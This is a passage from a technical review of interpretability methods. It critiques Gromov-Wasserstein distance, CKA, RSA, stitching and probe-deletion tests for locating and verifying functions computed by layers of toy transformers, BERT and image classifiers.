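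The even starting point is a poor choice for a target like $c_1$. On the full grid of inputs, with a one-hot or circular coding, every row of the target's distance matrix has the same mean. All couplings therefore have the same cost in step 4, so the first move is arbitrary.

With Euclidean distances, at least one of the best couplings matches the inputs one-to-one, without splitting any of them. If two couplings differ by $\Delta$, the quadratic part of the change in the objective is $-2\,\mathrm{tr}(D_1 \Delta D_2 \Delta^\top)$. This is never positive, because the rows and columns of $\Delta$ sum to zero, and a Euclidean distance matrix is negative semidefinite on such vectors. The objective is therefore concave, so it reaches its minimum at a one-to-one matching. When Gao and colleagues plotted couplings between layers of BERT for 16 reviews, every coupling was one-to-one, but none matched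 every review with itself.

### Scale and normalisation

Multiplying all the activations by a constant changes GW, but not CKA or RSA. If a layer held the one-hot code of $c_1$ multiplied by 3, its GW distance from the code itself would be 7.9 instead of 0. In a search through 93 representations, a layer may therefore have the lowest raw distance only because its activations are the right size.

The usual remedy is to rescale both sides first. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026), which uses GW to cross-check CKA between layers, divides each distance matrix by its mean. Houry and colleagues scale each set of points to a radius of 1. The choice of scaling affects the result, since one outlying input can determine the radius but has little effect on the mean. Rescaling also magnifies the small differences in a layer whose activations barely vary between inputs, so noise can look like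 structure.

The scale of the distances can also make the solver fail. A popular faster version of GW adds a penalty of strength $\varepsilon$ that favours spread-out couplings. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* used it with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ on unnormalised distances between 5,000 inputs, and it returned exactly 0.0 for every comparison, which would indicate a perfect match each time. The paper treats this as a failure and suggests that the distances were far too large for so small an $\varepsilon$.

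### Results on Model L

Gao and colleagues computed the GW distance from each of the 93 representations in Model L to each of the three sums:

| Target | Closest representations | GW distance |
|---|---|---|
| $c_1$ | output of block 1 | 0.02 |
| $c_2$ | output of block 2 | 0.03 |
| $c$ | outputs of blocks 2 and 3, and seven others | about 0.04 |

For $c_1$ and $c_2$, the closest representation is the one that training forced to hold the value. The linear probe found 22 perfect matches for each, so GW is more specific here. The result for $c$ is less convincing, because the third block still had to compute $c$ from the output of block 2, and the linear probe didn't find it there.

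Whether 0.02 is a small distance depends on the coding of the target, which Gao and colleagues don't state. A useful comparison is an uninformative layer in which all inputs are equally far apart, so that nothing groups them by $c_1$. Suppose the target is one-hot, a fraction $q$ of pairs share a value, and we divide both distance matrices by their means. The target distances are then 0 for pairs that share a value and $1/(1-q)$ for the rest, while the layer's distances are all 1 (ignoring each input's distance to itself). Every one-to-one coupling gives the same result,

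$$q \cdot 1^2 + (1-q)\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^2 = \frac{q}{1-q}.$$

For $c_1$, $q = 1/59$ and the distance is 0.017. The distance is 0.033 for $c_2$ and about 0.06 for $c$. With this coding, the reported 0.02 and 0.03 would be no better than the scores of the uninformative layer. If the target were an integer, that layer would be at a distance of 0.50 from $c_1$, and 0.02 would be an excellent match. It would also be surprising, because the output of block 1 has to hold $b$ as well, which should add to the distances. The reported distances may be close to 0.017 and 0.033 by coincidence, but we can't tell without the uninformative layer's scores as a baseline.

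Gao and colleagues conclude that GW can be a reliable alternative to probes, but their evidence comes from Model L, where linear probes already score perfectly. An alternative would have been most useful on Model E, where linear probes failed. The February 2025 revision of the paper gives no GW distances from Model E to the three sums, so it does not show that GW does better there.

### GW can't distinguish a sum from a difference

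A more basic problem is that GW may match different inputs with each other. Consider

$$s(a,b) = (a+b) \bmod 59 \qquad \text{and} \qquad t(a,b) = (a-b) \bmod 59$$

on all 3,481 inputs. They agree only if $2b$ is a multiple of 59, which requires $b = 0$, so they agree on one input in 59. Yet their GW distance is 0.

**Proof that the GW distance is 0.** Let $\sigma(a,b) = (a,\, -b \bmod 59)$. This relabelling sends every input to a different partner unless $b = 0$, and it uses every input once. Also,

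$$t(\sigma(a,b)) = (a + b) \bmod 59 = s(a,b).$$

Suppose we match each input $x$ in the first representation with $\sigma(x)$ in the second. Whatever the coding, $s(x)$ and $t(\sigma(x))$ have the same code, so the distance between the codes of $s(x)$ and $s(x')$ equals the distance between the codes of $t(\sigma(x))$ and $t(\sigma(x'))$. Every term with nonzero weight in the objective is therefore 0. No term can be negative, so 0 is the minimum.

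**Proof that CKA is 0.** The values of $s$ and $t$ determine the input, since $2a = s + t$ and $2b = s - t$ modulo 59, and one can divide by 2 modulo an odd number. Each of the $59^2$ combinations of $s$ and $t$ therefore occurs exactly once, which makes the two values independent. Let $\varphi_j$ be the code of the value $j$ after subtracting the mean code, so that $\sum_j \varphi_j = 0$. The matrix in the numerator of CKA is

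$$\sum_{a,b} \varphi_{s(a,b)}\, \varphi_{t(a,b)}^\top = \Big(\sum_{j} \varphi_j\Big)\Big(\sum_{k} \varphi_k\Big)^\top = 0.$$

The same relabelling shows that any layer has exactly the same GW distance from $s$ as from $t$, because one can turn a coupling with either target into an equally good coupling with the other. The problem goes beyond differences. With $\sigma(a,b) = ((a+b) \bmod 59,\, b)$, the proof works for $s$ and the raw input $a$, and by symmetry for $b$. GW therefore can't distinguish a layer that adds its inputs from one that copies one of them. The output of block 1 in Model L holds both $c_1$ and $b$, and on the full grid its distances from the two are identical. (On a random 1,000 inputs, the values no longer occur equally often, so the distances are only approximately equal.)

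The rival functions proposed earlier as a check on probes are useless here, because GW gives them all the same distance as the target. GW measures the shape of the target, that is, how many values it has, how often each occurs and how far apart their codes are.

The GW formula matches inputs, since both distance matrices have one row and one column per input. Gao and colleagues instead describe the method as finding the best permutation of "representation dimensions", which would mean matching the units of one layer with those of another. They also recommend GW because it ignores the order of the units, which is arbitrary in a neural network, but RSA with Euclidean distances and CKA ignore it too. Unlike those methods, GW also ignores the order of the inputs, but when we test a hypothesised function, we already know which row of the target belongs to which row of the layer.

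### Keeping the inputs paired

The simplest remedy is to match every input with itself, by setting $\pi_{ii} = 1/n$ and all other entries to 0. The objective becomes

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,k}\big(D_1(i,k) - D_2(i,k)\big)^2,$$

a plain comparison of two distance matrices that needs no search. Gao and colleagues include essentially this measure among their baselines and describe it as an approximation to GW. For testing a function, it is the better measure of the two. The table compares several possible layers with a one-hot target for $c_1$, after dividing each distance matrix by its mean:

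| What the layer holds | GW | Inputs matched with themselves | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c_1$, one-hot | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $c_1$, on a circle | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| $(a-b) \bmod 59$, one-hot | 0 | 0.034 | 0 |
| $a$ alone, one-hot | 0 | 0.034 | 0 |
| All inputs equally far apart | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.13 |

Fixing the coupling removes the false zeros, but 0.034 still looks small for unrelated functions, and it is smaller than the 0.22 for a layer that holds $c_1$ exactly, as points on a circle. Most pairs of inputs have different values under any of these functions, so nearly all one-hot distances are equal, and they agree even when the functions are unrelated. RSA corrects for this by correlating the two lists of distances, which gives a correlation close to 0 between $s$ and $t$. The coding problem remains for all three measures.

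Free matching has one advantage with circular codings. If the layer holds $c_1$ on a circle of frequency 5 and the target is a circle of frequency 1, CKA is 0, meaning no similarity. Relabelling the inputs can turn one circle into the other, so the GW distance is also 0, which for a distance means a perfect match. A researcher could therefore use GW to check whether a layer contains a single circle of 59 points without guessing the frequency, then use a softmax probe to find out which function the circle represents.

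Another remedy is to keep the search but check how much of the coupling's weight lies on the diagonal, where each input is matched with itself. For $s$ and $t$, any coupling with zero distance has at most 1/59 of its weight there, because it must match all 59 inputs with a given value of $s$ to inputs that all have the same value of $t$, and only one input has both values.

A large diagonal share is good evidence that the two representations agree input by input, but a small share is ambiguous. If a layer holds only $c_1$, the 59 inputs with the same $c_1$ are interchangeable, and a perfect coupling can permute them. With a one-hot coding, it can also permute the 59 values of $c_1$. So the solver might match a layer perfectly with the right target and leave nothing on the diagonal. The same ambiguity applies to the 16 reviews. Gao and colleagues take the off-diagonal couplings as a sign that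 simpler distances would work poorly, but both layers received the same reviews, so the correct matching was known.

Adding a small penalty for weight off the diagonal could remove the ambiguity, because it would favour the coupling closest to the identity among those that are equally good. This would be a case of fused GW, a variant that Seyedi and colleagues describe, which combines the internal distances with a direct penalty for each match. The diagonal share would then be 100% for $c_1$ against itself and at most about 1/59 for $s$ against $t$, provided the solver finds the best coupling. Nobody appears to have tried this on a network. Starting the solver from the identity is also worthwhile, because each step can only lower the objective, so the result can't be worse than the plain comparison.

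### Matching units instead of inputs

Optimal transport can also match the units of two representations, which is what Gao and colleagues' text describes. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, describe each unit by its activations on all $n$ inputs, that is, by a column of the representation instead of a row. Two columns always have the same length, even if the layers have different widths, and their entries refer to the same inputs. Columns therefore live in a shared space, and the ordinary Wasserstein distance applies:

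$$d(X,Y) = \sqrt{\min_{P}\, \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, \|x_i - y_j\|^2}.$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_j$ are columns of the two representations, which have $N_x$ and $N_y$ units. Each row of $P$ sums to $1/N_x$ and each column to $1/N_y$. The best coupling pairs the units one to one if the widths are equal, but otherwise has to split some of them, which is why the matching is called "soft". The problem is a linear programme, so every local optimum is global.

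After centring the columns and scaling them to length 1, one can report the average correlation between matched units instead of a distance. For one-hot codes of $s$ and $t$, every such correlation is 0, so soft matching correctly indicates that the codes have nothing in common, whereas GW does not.

Soft matching is stricter than a probe because it depends on single units. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) extends the method to match layers as well as units, and contrasts it with RSA and CKA, which are unaffected by rotations. Khosla and Williams found that the behaviour of single units recurs across networks more than chance would predict, even in deep layers. But a network can represent a function that no single unit computes. In the exclusive-or network, the correlations of $u$ and $v$ with exclusive or are 0 and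 −0.58, so the soft-matching score is −0.29, although $u - 2v$ gives the function exactly.

The method also requires every unit to be matched. If a layer had 59 units for the values of $c_1$ and another 59 for those of $b$, its score against a one-hot $c_1$ would be only 0.5. An older alternative, semi-matching, pairs each unit on one side with its most similar unit on the other and ignores the rest. Matching each target unit to the layer would give a score of 1 here. Khosla and Williams object that semi-matching makes a wide layer look similar to almost anything, and give an example of two uncorrelated three-unit networks that both match a six-unit network perfectly. This is a serious flaw in a distance between networks, but it matters less when testing for a hypothesised function, where the question is only whether the layer contains the target. A wide layer also offers more chances of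 an accidental match, however, so the score should be compared with a random-network baseline.

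## Finding stages in a network without a hypothesised function

Without a hypothesised function, a probe has no target to predict, so a researcher can only guess targets and test them one at a time. Even for the modular sums, there are 70,209 targets of the form $(ia + jb) \bmod m$ with $m$ from 2 to 59 and $i$ and $j$ below $m$, so testing them all on 93 representations would take 6.5 million probes. These targets include $c_1$ but not $c_2$, which takes two remainders in succession. For networks that process sentences or images, it isn't clear which family of targets to try first. Gao and colleagues therefore compare the layers with one another and look for groups.

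### Comparing every layer with every other

1. Run the network on a set of inputs and record the representation at each layer.
2. Compute a distance or similarity for every pair of layers. The result is a square table, usually drawn as a heat map.
3. Look for blocks along the diagonal. These are runs of consecutive layers that resemble one another more than they resemble the layers outside.
4. Use a clustering algorithm to place the boundaries.
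5. Treat each boundary as a place where the network may have finished one function and started another, and look there for a hypothesis.

The tables can be large. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) records 11 representations in each layer and uses linear CKA to compare every pair across all layers, which gives 61,776 pairs for a 32-layer model.

For the fourth step, Gao and colleagues use spectral clustering, which groups layers by the eigenvectors of a matrix derived from their similarities and ignores their order. Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, allow only groups of consecutive layers and look for the cuts that make similarity high within groups and low between them. With 12 layers, there are only 11 ways to make two such groups and 55 to make three.

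Both algorithms can return groups even if the network changes gradually and has no stages. *What Do Lorentz-Equivariant Jet Taggers Learn?* (2026) describes gradual change in three networks that classify particle jets from collisions. Neighbouring layers were very similar and distant ones less so, with no sharp change anywhere.

### Models L and E

If we number the 93 representations of Model L from 0 in the order of computation, its first two stages end at number 30 (the output of block 1) and number 61 (the output of block 2). Using the GW distance, Gao and colleagues found three groups:

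- roughly 20 to 44, together with 52 to 72
- roughly 12 to 19, together with 45 to 51
- the first few and the last few, which mainly resemble themselves.

There are as many groups as functions, but the groups are in the wrong places, since the first one runs across both 30 and 61. This is partly unavoidable, because each block's output is the next block's input, so 30 and 31 are identical.

The groups seem to reflect the kind of quantity each representation is. In a one-block model trained on a single modular sum, Gao and colleagues identify representations 13 to 16 as the match scores between queries and keys, and 17 to 20 as attention weights. If Model L's representations are in the same order, the match scores and attention weights of its second block are numbers 44 to 51. The second group would then be almost exactly the match scores and attention weights of the first two blocks, even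 though the two blocks belong to different stages of the task.

The same problem affects Gao and colleagues' conclusion that attention does most of the computation in the one-block model. They infer this because the largest changes occur at the match scores and attention weights. But these quantities differ in kind from the vectors before and after them, so the distances might be large whatever the network computed. An untrained network would be a useful baseline.

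In Model E, the distances are smaller, and the representations from about number 64 onwards all look alike. Gao and colleagues suggest that the early layers do most of the computation and leave little for the third block. However, their linear probe read the answer $c$ perfectly from only six of the 93 representations. It therefore failed to do so for at least 23 of these 29 similar-looking representations, but succeeded for at least one of them, the output of block 3.

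Other measures divide Model L differently. RSA and CKA show groups within the attention layers and across blocks. Augmented GW, which matches units as well as inputs, is most sensitive to attention. Comparing distance matrices directly, with every input matched to itself, distinguishes the last few layers of each block. In block 1, the linear probe also first decoded $c_1$ perfectly in those layers. So the simplest measure is arguably the most useful on the one network with known stages.

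### BERT and a small image classifier

For BERT, Gao and colleagues compared only the outputs of the 12 blocks, which are all the same kind of quantity. They fine-tuned the model to judge whether Yelp reviews are positive, which raised its accuracy from 49.29% to 97.87%. Before fine-tuning, the blocks differed little. Afterwards, the first large change came at block 9, and blocks 10 to 12 formed their own group. Spectral clustering separated blocks 1 to 8 from blocks 9 to 12. The pattern was similar for three random seeds and persisted more weakly in models with up to 95% of the weights removed.

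The boundary depends on the data. On SST2, another sentiment dataset, the first large changes came at blocks 10 and 11, and block 12 was distinct from the rest. The boundary also develops gradually during training. On Yelp, the last block began to differ by step 300, and blocks 9 to 11 followed between steps 3,000 and 15,000.

The late blocks may form a group because they sort the reviews into a positive and a negative cluster. Any two layers that do this have similar distances between their representations of the reviews. The comparison suggests this explanation but can't confirm it. A probe for sentiment at each block would test it directly.

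On Yelp, CKA shows blocks much like GW's, with more variation inside them. CKA ignores the overall scale of the activations, so a change of scale alone doesn't explain the boundary between blocks. RSA and the other measures that can compare layers of different widths show no clear blocks on Yelp, although RSA does on SST2.

The third network, ResNet9, is a small image classifier with 91.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10. GW divides it into three or four groups, while RSA and CKA show gradual change. Gao and colleagues prefer GW because its divisions are the clearest and match visible changes in the activations for a picture of a ship. The ship's shape blurs after the third convolution and has almost disappeared after the fifth.

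But a clearer picture isn't necessarily more accurate, and the change across layers may really be gradual. One image judged by eye can't settle which is right. Two of the boundaries, at the fifth and the last convolution, coincide with changes in the number of channels (from 128 to 256 and back), which can alter distances by themselves. However, the architecture isn't the whole explanation, because the same network with random weights showed no clear groups.

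### Do fine-tuning and pruning confirm the boundary?

If BERT's task-specific work happens in blocks 9 to 12, it should be enough to train only those. Gao and colleagues froze the earlier blocks and fine-tuned the rest on Yelp, with a new classification layer on top:

| Blocks trained | Accuracy (%) | Loss from freezing one more block |
|---|---|---|
| All | 97.87 | – |
| 8 to 12 | 97.47 | – |
| 9 to 12 | 97.43 | 0.04 |
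| 10 to 12 | 97.19 | 0.24 |
| 11 and 12 | 96.70 | 0.49 |
| 12 only | 93.11 | 3.59 |

Freezing block 9 causes six times the loss that freezing block 8 does, which Gao and colleagues take as support for the boundary. But the loss keeps growing with each block frozen, and freezing block 11 causes by far the largest. A network with no boundary could easily show the same pattern, because each step leaves fewer blocks that can adapt. The early differences are also small enough to be noise, since their model with 70% of its weights removed scored 1.2 points higher than the one with 25% removed. A better test would train four consecutive blocks at a time, such as 5 to 8 or 7 to 10, and check whether 9 to 12 stands out.

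The pruning check is weaker. Gao and colleagues kept only the first few blocks of the pretrained BERT, and four blocks reached 97.86% on Yelp, almost the same as all 12. They chose four because the last four blocks stood out in the GW comparison, but they removed those blocks, so the result only shows that four blocks are enough for this task. On SST2, two blocks scored 91.86%, while four and eight both scored 90.25%, so accuracy doesn't depend on depth in any simple way.

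Jacobs and colleagues provide a stronger check. They found blocks in vision transformers by comparing each token's vector at different layers, then tested whether layers in the same block do similar work. In DINOv2, an image model, replacing a layer with another from the same block preserved accuracy, while using one from a different block destroyed it. They also trained a network to reproduce all of DINOv2's intermediate activations by applying the same few layers repeatedly. With only two distinct layers, it recovered 96% of DINOv2's linear-probe accuracy. In smaller tests, block boundaries based on similarity often beat random ones by more than one standard deviation.

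These tests check whether layers are interchangeable, which isn't quite the same as whether they compute one function together. In Model L, for example, the steps that compute $c_1$ belong to one stage but do different things. Layers in different blocks are also usually further apart, so it would be fairest to compare swaps over equal distances.

### Blocks without stages

Layers of a transformer resemble one another partly because each adds its result to a running vector. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* works out how much similarity this produces by itself. Suppose every layer adds an update with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, uncorrelated with all other updates. After $i$ layers, the running vector has covariance $i\Sigma$. Its covariance with the vector after $j > i$ layers is also $i\Sigma$, because they share the first $i$ updates. So

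$$\mathrm{CKA}(h_i, h_j) = \frac{\|i\Sigma\|_F^2}{\|i\Sigma\|_F\,\|j\Sigma\|_F} = \frac{i}{j}.$$

No layer is special here, but the last layers seem to form a block in the table. In this 12-layer network, any two of the last four layers have a CKA of at least 0.75, while layers 1 and 4 have a CKA of only 0.25. If we split the network after layer 4, the average CKA is 0.67 within the two groups and 0.32 between them, so the groups could easily be mistaken for two stages.

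The paper summarises each table by an effective depth, which is 1 divided by the table's average entry. It equals the number of layers if they are all unrelated and 1 if they are all the same. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the effective depth is about 1.5 with trained weights and 1.1 with random ones. Across nine language models, training changed the effective depth by at most 0.018 of the number of layers. High similarity between layers is therefore weak evidence of what the network has learned, and a heat map needs a random-network baseline as much as a probe does.

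Blocks can also come from a handful of inputs. In 2021, *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* reported that large image classifiers contain long runs of layers with high CKA. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced these runs to a small group of images with very large activations. Inside a block, one principal component accounts for most of the variance. If its share approaches 1 in both layers, CKA reduces to

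$$\langle u_1, u_1' \rangle^2,$$

where $u_1$ and $u_1'$ are the two layers' first principal components over the inputs, scaled to length 1. The score then depends on almost nothing else.

The dominant images had blue backgrounds in one trained network and white backgrounds in another with the same architecture but a different random seed. Plain blue or white images made from a single pixel produced even larger activations in the corresponding network. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the most dominant 10% of images, the blocks disappeared in all three networks they examined, and in one of them leaving out 1% was enough. They could also train networks without the blocks that performed no worse on new images. So these blocks mostly reflected how strongly a few images activated the network.

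Dominant inputs can distort GW too. Suppose that a tenth of the inputs form a tight group far from the rest in each of two layers, but it is a different tenth in each. As the groups move further away from the other inputs, CKA approaches 0.01, because membership in one group barely correlates with membership in the other. GW, once distances are divided by their mean, approaches 0, a perfect match, because it can match one group with the other. Gao and colleagues cite Nguyen and colleagues but don't report a test that leaves out dominant inputs.

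In language models, a single token can have a similar effect. At layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, the activations at the first position are about 310 times as large as usual. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* averages the activations over all tokens in a passage. Scaling every token's vector to the same length before averaging lowered the effective depth from 1.5 to 1.1 for Llama and from 2.3 to 1.3 for Gemma-3-12B. Here the large activations had exaggerated the differences between layers.

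Whether blocks appear also depends on the similarity measure. In *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025) reproduced the usual blocks in ResNet-50 with CKA. When they compared only each input's nearest neighbours, the blocks in the later layers became fainter, and with their own neighbour-based measure those blocks disappeared. A boundary is more credible if it appears with several measures, remains after dominant inputs are removed, and is absent from an untrained network.

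### How far GW and CKA agree

*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* compares GW and CKA on three language models in a pilot study. For each model, it computed the GW distance between every pair of layers using 256 passages. The first three columns give the paper's rank correlations across layer pairs. The last column, calculated from those three, estimates how closely GW and CKA agree after controlling for the number of layers separating each pair.

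| Model | GW and CKA | GW and layers apart | CKA and layers apart | GW and CKA, layers apart held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | −0.86 | 0.45 | −0.48 | −0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.68 | 0.54 | −0.89 | −0.52 |
| OLMo-2-7B | −0.47 | 0.44 | −0.82 | −0.21 |

A negative correlation means agreement, because GW is a distance and CKA is a similarity. The two measures broadly agree, but in OLMo-2-7B most of the agreement comes from nearby layers being similar, which we would expect anyway. To find a stage, a measure has to detect differences between layers that aren't explained by how many layers separate them, and on those differences the agreement ranges from strong to slight.

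### Predicting one layer from another

A probe can also use another layer's activations as its target. This is one form of *stitching*, in which a simple map connects the first part of one network to the last part of another, or of the same network. Let $f_{\le i}$ be the first network up to layer $i$, $g_{\le j}$ the second up to layer $j$, and $g_{>j}$ the rest of the second. Researchers train the map $T$, usually a linear map plus a constant, in one of two ways:

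$$\text{direct matching:} \quad \min_T \; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|T(f_{\le i}(x)) - g_{\le j}(x)\big\|^2,$$
$$\text{task training:} \quad \min_T \; \mathbb{E}\; \mathcal{L}\big(g_{>j}(T(f_{\le i}(x))),\, y\big).$$

Direct matching is an ordinary linear regression. Task training instead minimises the loss $\mathcal{L}$ between the stitched network's output and the correct answer $y$, regardless of which activations the map must produce to do so.

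Task training seems the better test of whether two layers do the same job, because it asks whether the rest of the network can work with the result. But it fails a basic check. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, trained ten networks each of two types, ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, and looked for the layer most similar to a given one. Within a network, the answer should be the layer itself. Between two networks, it should be the layer at the same depth. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

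| Measure | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Two networks, ResNet | Two networks, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-trained stitching | 63.75 | 24.17 | 35.28 | 10.00 |
| Direct matching (by its error) | 100 | 100 | 92.50 | 25.19 |
| CKA | 100 | 100 | 96.11 | 34.81 |

In the transformer, task-trained stitching rated a different layer as closer to a given layer than that layer itself about three times out of four. Balogh and Jelasity started each map from the direct-matching solution, which passes the check, so training on the task must have caused the failure. They attribute it to the map learning to produce activations that are unlike any the later layers normally receive but still lead to the right answer. The score then partly reflects what the map has learned, as with an overly powerful probe.

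Direct matching has a further use, because its errors can suggest a function. In the exclusive-or network, we can predict the middle layer, $u = x_1 + x_2$ and $v = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, from the inputs. A linear map gets $u$ exactly right. Its best prediction of $v$ is $\frac12(x_1 + x_2) - \frac14$, which leaves these errors:

| Input | $v$ | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
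| 01 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The linear map explains 91% of the layer's variance, so the two layers look very similar. But its error depends only on whether exactly one input is 1, so the 9% it misses is exclusive or, with different numbers for true and false. In a real layer with hundreds of nonlinear units, the errors would mix many functions and be much harder to interpret.

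### Recovering a layer's input

A layer's own input can also serve as the target. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, studied nine image classifiers whose layers apply the same filters to one small patch at a time. For each layer, they fitted a linear map from its output back to its input patches, using 40,000 patches for training and 8,000 for validation. The held-out $R^2$ measures how much of its input a single layer preserves in a linearly readable form, whereas a comparison of distant layers spans several steps.

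In seven of the nine networks, recoverability fell from about 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last, excluding layers that take input from only one position. Recoverability followed compression more consistently than depth. Spiridonov and colleagues measured compression as the number of principal components needed for 98% of the input's variance, divided by the number of output channels. Its rank correlation with recoverability was between −0.55 and −0.91 in every network, while depth had no significant correlation with recoverability in two of them. A sharp drop in recoverability therefore doesn't necessarily mark the end of a stage, at which the network discards information that later layers don't use.

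A drop may therefore only mean that the layer is narrow. To isolate what training changed, Spiridonov and colleagues subtract the score of a random layer of the same shape from the trained layer's score. The difference varied between architectures. More powerful decoders recovered more, but in 18 of 20 cases they didn't change whether the trained or the random layer scored higher. The places where training changed recoverability most are probably better candidates for stages than the largest drops.

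### From a boundary to a hypothesis

None of these comparisons can identify the function a stage computes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this about GW, and *What Do Lorentz-Equivariant Jet Taggers Learn?* likewise says that its CKA tables don't show which physical quantities the layers encode.

A better similarity measure wouldn't help, because networks that compute different functions can have identical heat maps. Replacing $b$ with $-b \bmod 59$ before it enters Model L makes the first stage compute $(a - b) \bmod 59$ instead of $(a + b) \bmod 59$, and the later stages change as well. Over all 3,481 inputs, each layer's representation has the same rows as before, reordered in the same way at every layer. This leaves all CKA, RSA and GW scores between layers unchanged, along with all direct-matching errors, so the heat maps are identical even though the two networks compute different functions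 at every stage. The same argument works for any relabelling of the inputs.

Finding the function requires looking at which inputs the rows belong to. A simple method is to list the pairs of inputs whose representations move closest together between the layer before a boundary and the layer after it. If many of these pairs have equal sums, such as (40, 30) and (41, 29), then $a + b$ is an obvious candidate. It is best to use half of the inputs for this and keep the other half for testing the candidate with a probe.

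## Testing by intervention whether the network uses the function

Probes and similarity scores don't measure what the later layers do, so, as the exclusive-or network showed, they can't establish whether a network uses a value. Testing this requires changing the value inside the network and observing what happens to the output.

### Decodable values that the task doesn't need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on tasks for which a certain property was useless, then checked whether a probe could still recover it. The networks had to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the tense experiment, one network was trained only on pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense was useless for classifying them. Another was trained on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses. Ravichander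 and colleagues then froze both networks and trained a small MLP to predict the tense of other sentences.

A probe for tense scored 82.8% on a recurrent network trained on data where tense was useless, and 82.9% on the same kind of network trained on data where tense varied. Guessing gives 50%. Much of the probe's accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors that both networks started with. With random starting vectors, the scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, which were still above guessing and almost equal. In an artificial version of the experiment, networks compared the first letters of two strings, and a probe could tell whether a string contained the letter "c", which the experimenters had inserted at random. Networks with smaller hidden layers kept less of this useless information.

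These networks were small and old, but large language models show similar gaps. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines trials on which a model gave the wrong answer. In 73.9% of them, a linear probe on the final layer still recovered the right answer, about 37 times the rate of guessing. Probes can also fail to show where an effect arises. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe distinguished two kinds of task at every layer of Chameleon-7B, but interventions had their largest effect at layer 5.

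Even when a network uses a value, a probe for that value may rely on different parts of the representation than the network does. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in the language model Gemma-2-9B. The study split the activations into thousands of features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild activations from a few features at a time. It ranked the features by their weight in the probe and, separately, by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Deleting 16 features that ranked high in both flipped 13% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that were important only for the probe and 1% for random features. The difference between the first two groups was smaller, at 12% compared with 8.5%, when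 the features were ranked on half of the statements and tested on the other half.

### Deleting what the probe found

The most common removal test scales the probe's weight vector to length 1, calls it $\hat w$, and deletes that direction from the activations while the network runs:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w.$$

Researchers tend to take a large drop in the network's accuracy as evidence that it needs the value, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't. Both conclusions assume that the deletion removed the value from the layer. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, checked this by fitting a new probe to the activations after the deletion. The networks had learned three tasks:

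- **Parity:** after each digit of a binary string, report whether the number of 1s so far is odd.
- **Permutations:** each token rearranges three objects in one of two ways, and the network reports the combined effect so far, which has six possible values.
- **Brackets:** report the current nesting depth, up to 10.

Jiang trained five architectures on each of the three tasks, including a transformer and Mamba, a newer alternative that updates a running state. Each architecture had four layers of 128 activations and was trained with four random seeds, for 60 networks in total. In 58 of them, the new probe scored within 0.02 of the original. Deleting the direction reduced accuracy by up to about a third on brackets and by at most 4.9% on the other two tasks. Because the value was still present after the deletion, neither result shows whether the networks needed it.

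The reason is easiest to see for a target with two values. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the layer's mean activations for the two values. After the deletion, the means still differ by

$$\delta - (\delta \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w,$$

which is zero only if $\hat w$ points along $\delta$. It usually doesn't, because a fitted probe avoids directions in which other information varies a lot. A new probe can use the remaining difference. Deleting $\delta$ instead would make the means equal, and then no linear probe fitted to those activations by least squares or logistic regression could do better than a constant guess. A value like $c_1$ may take up more directions. If a layer holds it on five circles, each circle determines it, so one has to delete all ten directions.

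Jiang used a more laborious method, which fits a probe, deletes its direction, fits another, and continues until no linear probe beats guessing or 100 directions are gone. As a control, Jiang deleted equally many random directions. The table gives the results for the transformers, where a drop of 1 means that accuracy fell to the level of guessing:

| Task and layer | Directions deleted | New probe's accuracy (guessing) | Drop | Drop with random directions |
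|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, last layer | 96 | 0.66 (0.50) | 0.95 | 0.001 |
| Permutations, last layer | 96 | 0.19 (0.17) | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Brackets, first layer | 100 | 0.31 (0.09) | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Brackets, first layer | 32 | – | 0.83 | 0.04 |

Networks that had seemed not to need the parity lost nearly all their accuracy when Jiang deleted it. This is partly expected, since the parity is the network's own answer and the deletion came after the last block, just before the output weights. The bracket result is better evidence, because three blocks followed the deletion and removing 32 of the 128 directions was enough.

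In one Mamba network, by contrast, deleting 23 directions from the last layer left a new probe at 0.514 on parity, barely above guessing, but didn't reduce the network's accuracy. The layer must still have contained the parity in a nonlinear form. A removal test based on linear probes can therefore miss a value that the network uses.

In larger, pretrained models, the parity usually remained partly decodable even after 256 directions were deleted, though this removed 71% of Pythia-160M's above-chance accuracy, while deleting random directions removed only 2%. The layer where the probe did best also differed from the layer most sensitive to deletion. On brackets, the probe on Pythia-160M peaked at the last of 12 layers, while deleting a single direction did the most damage at the eighth.

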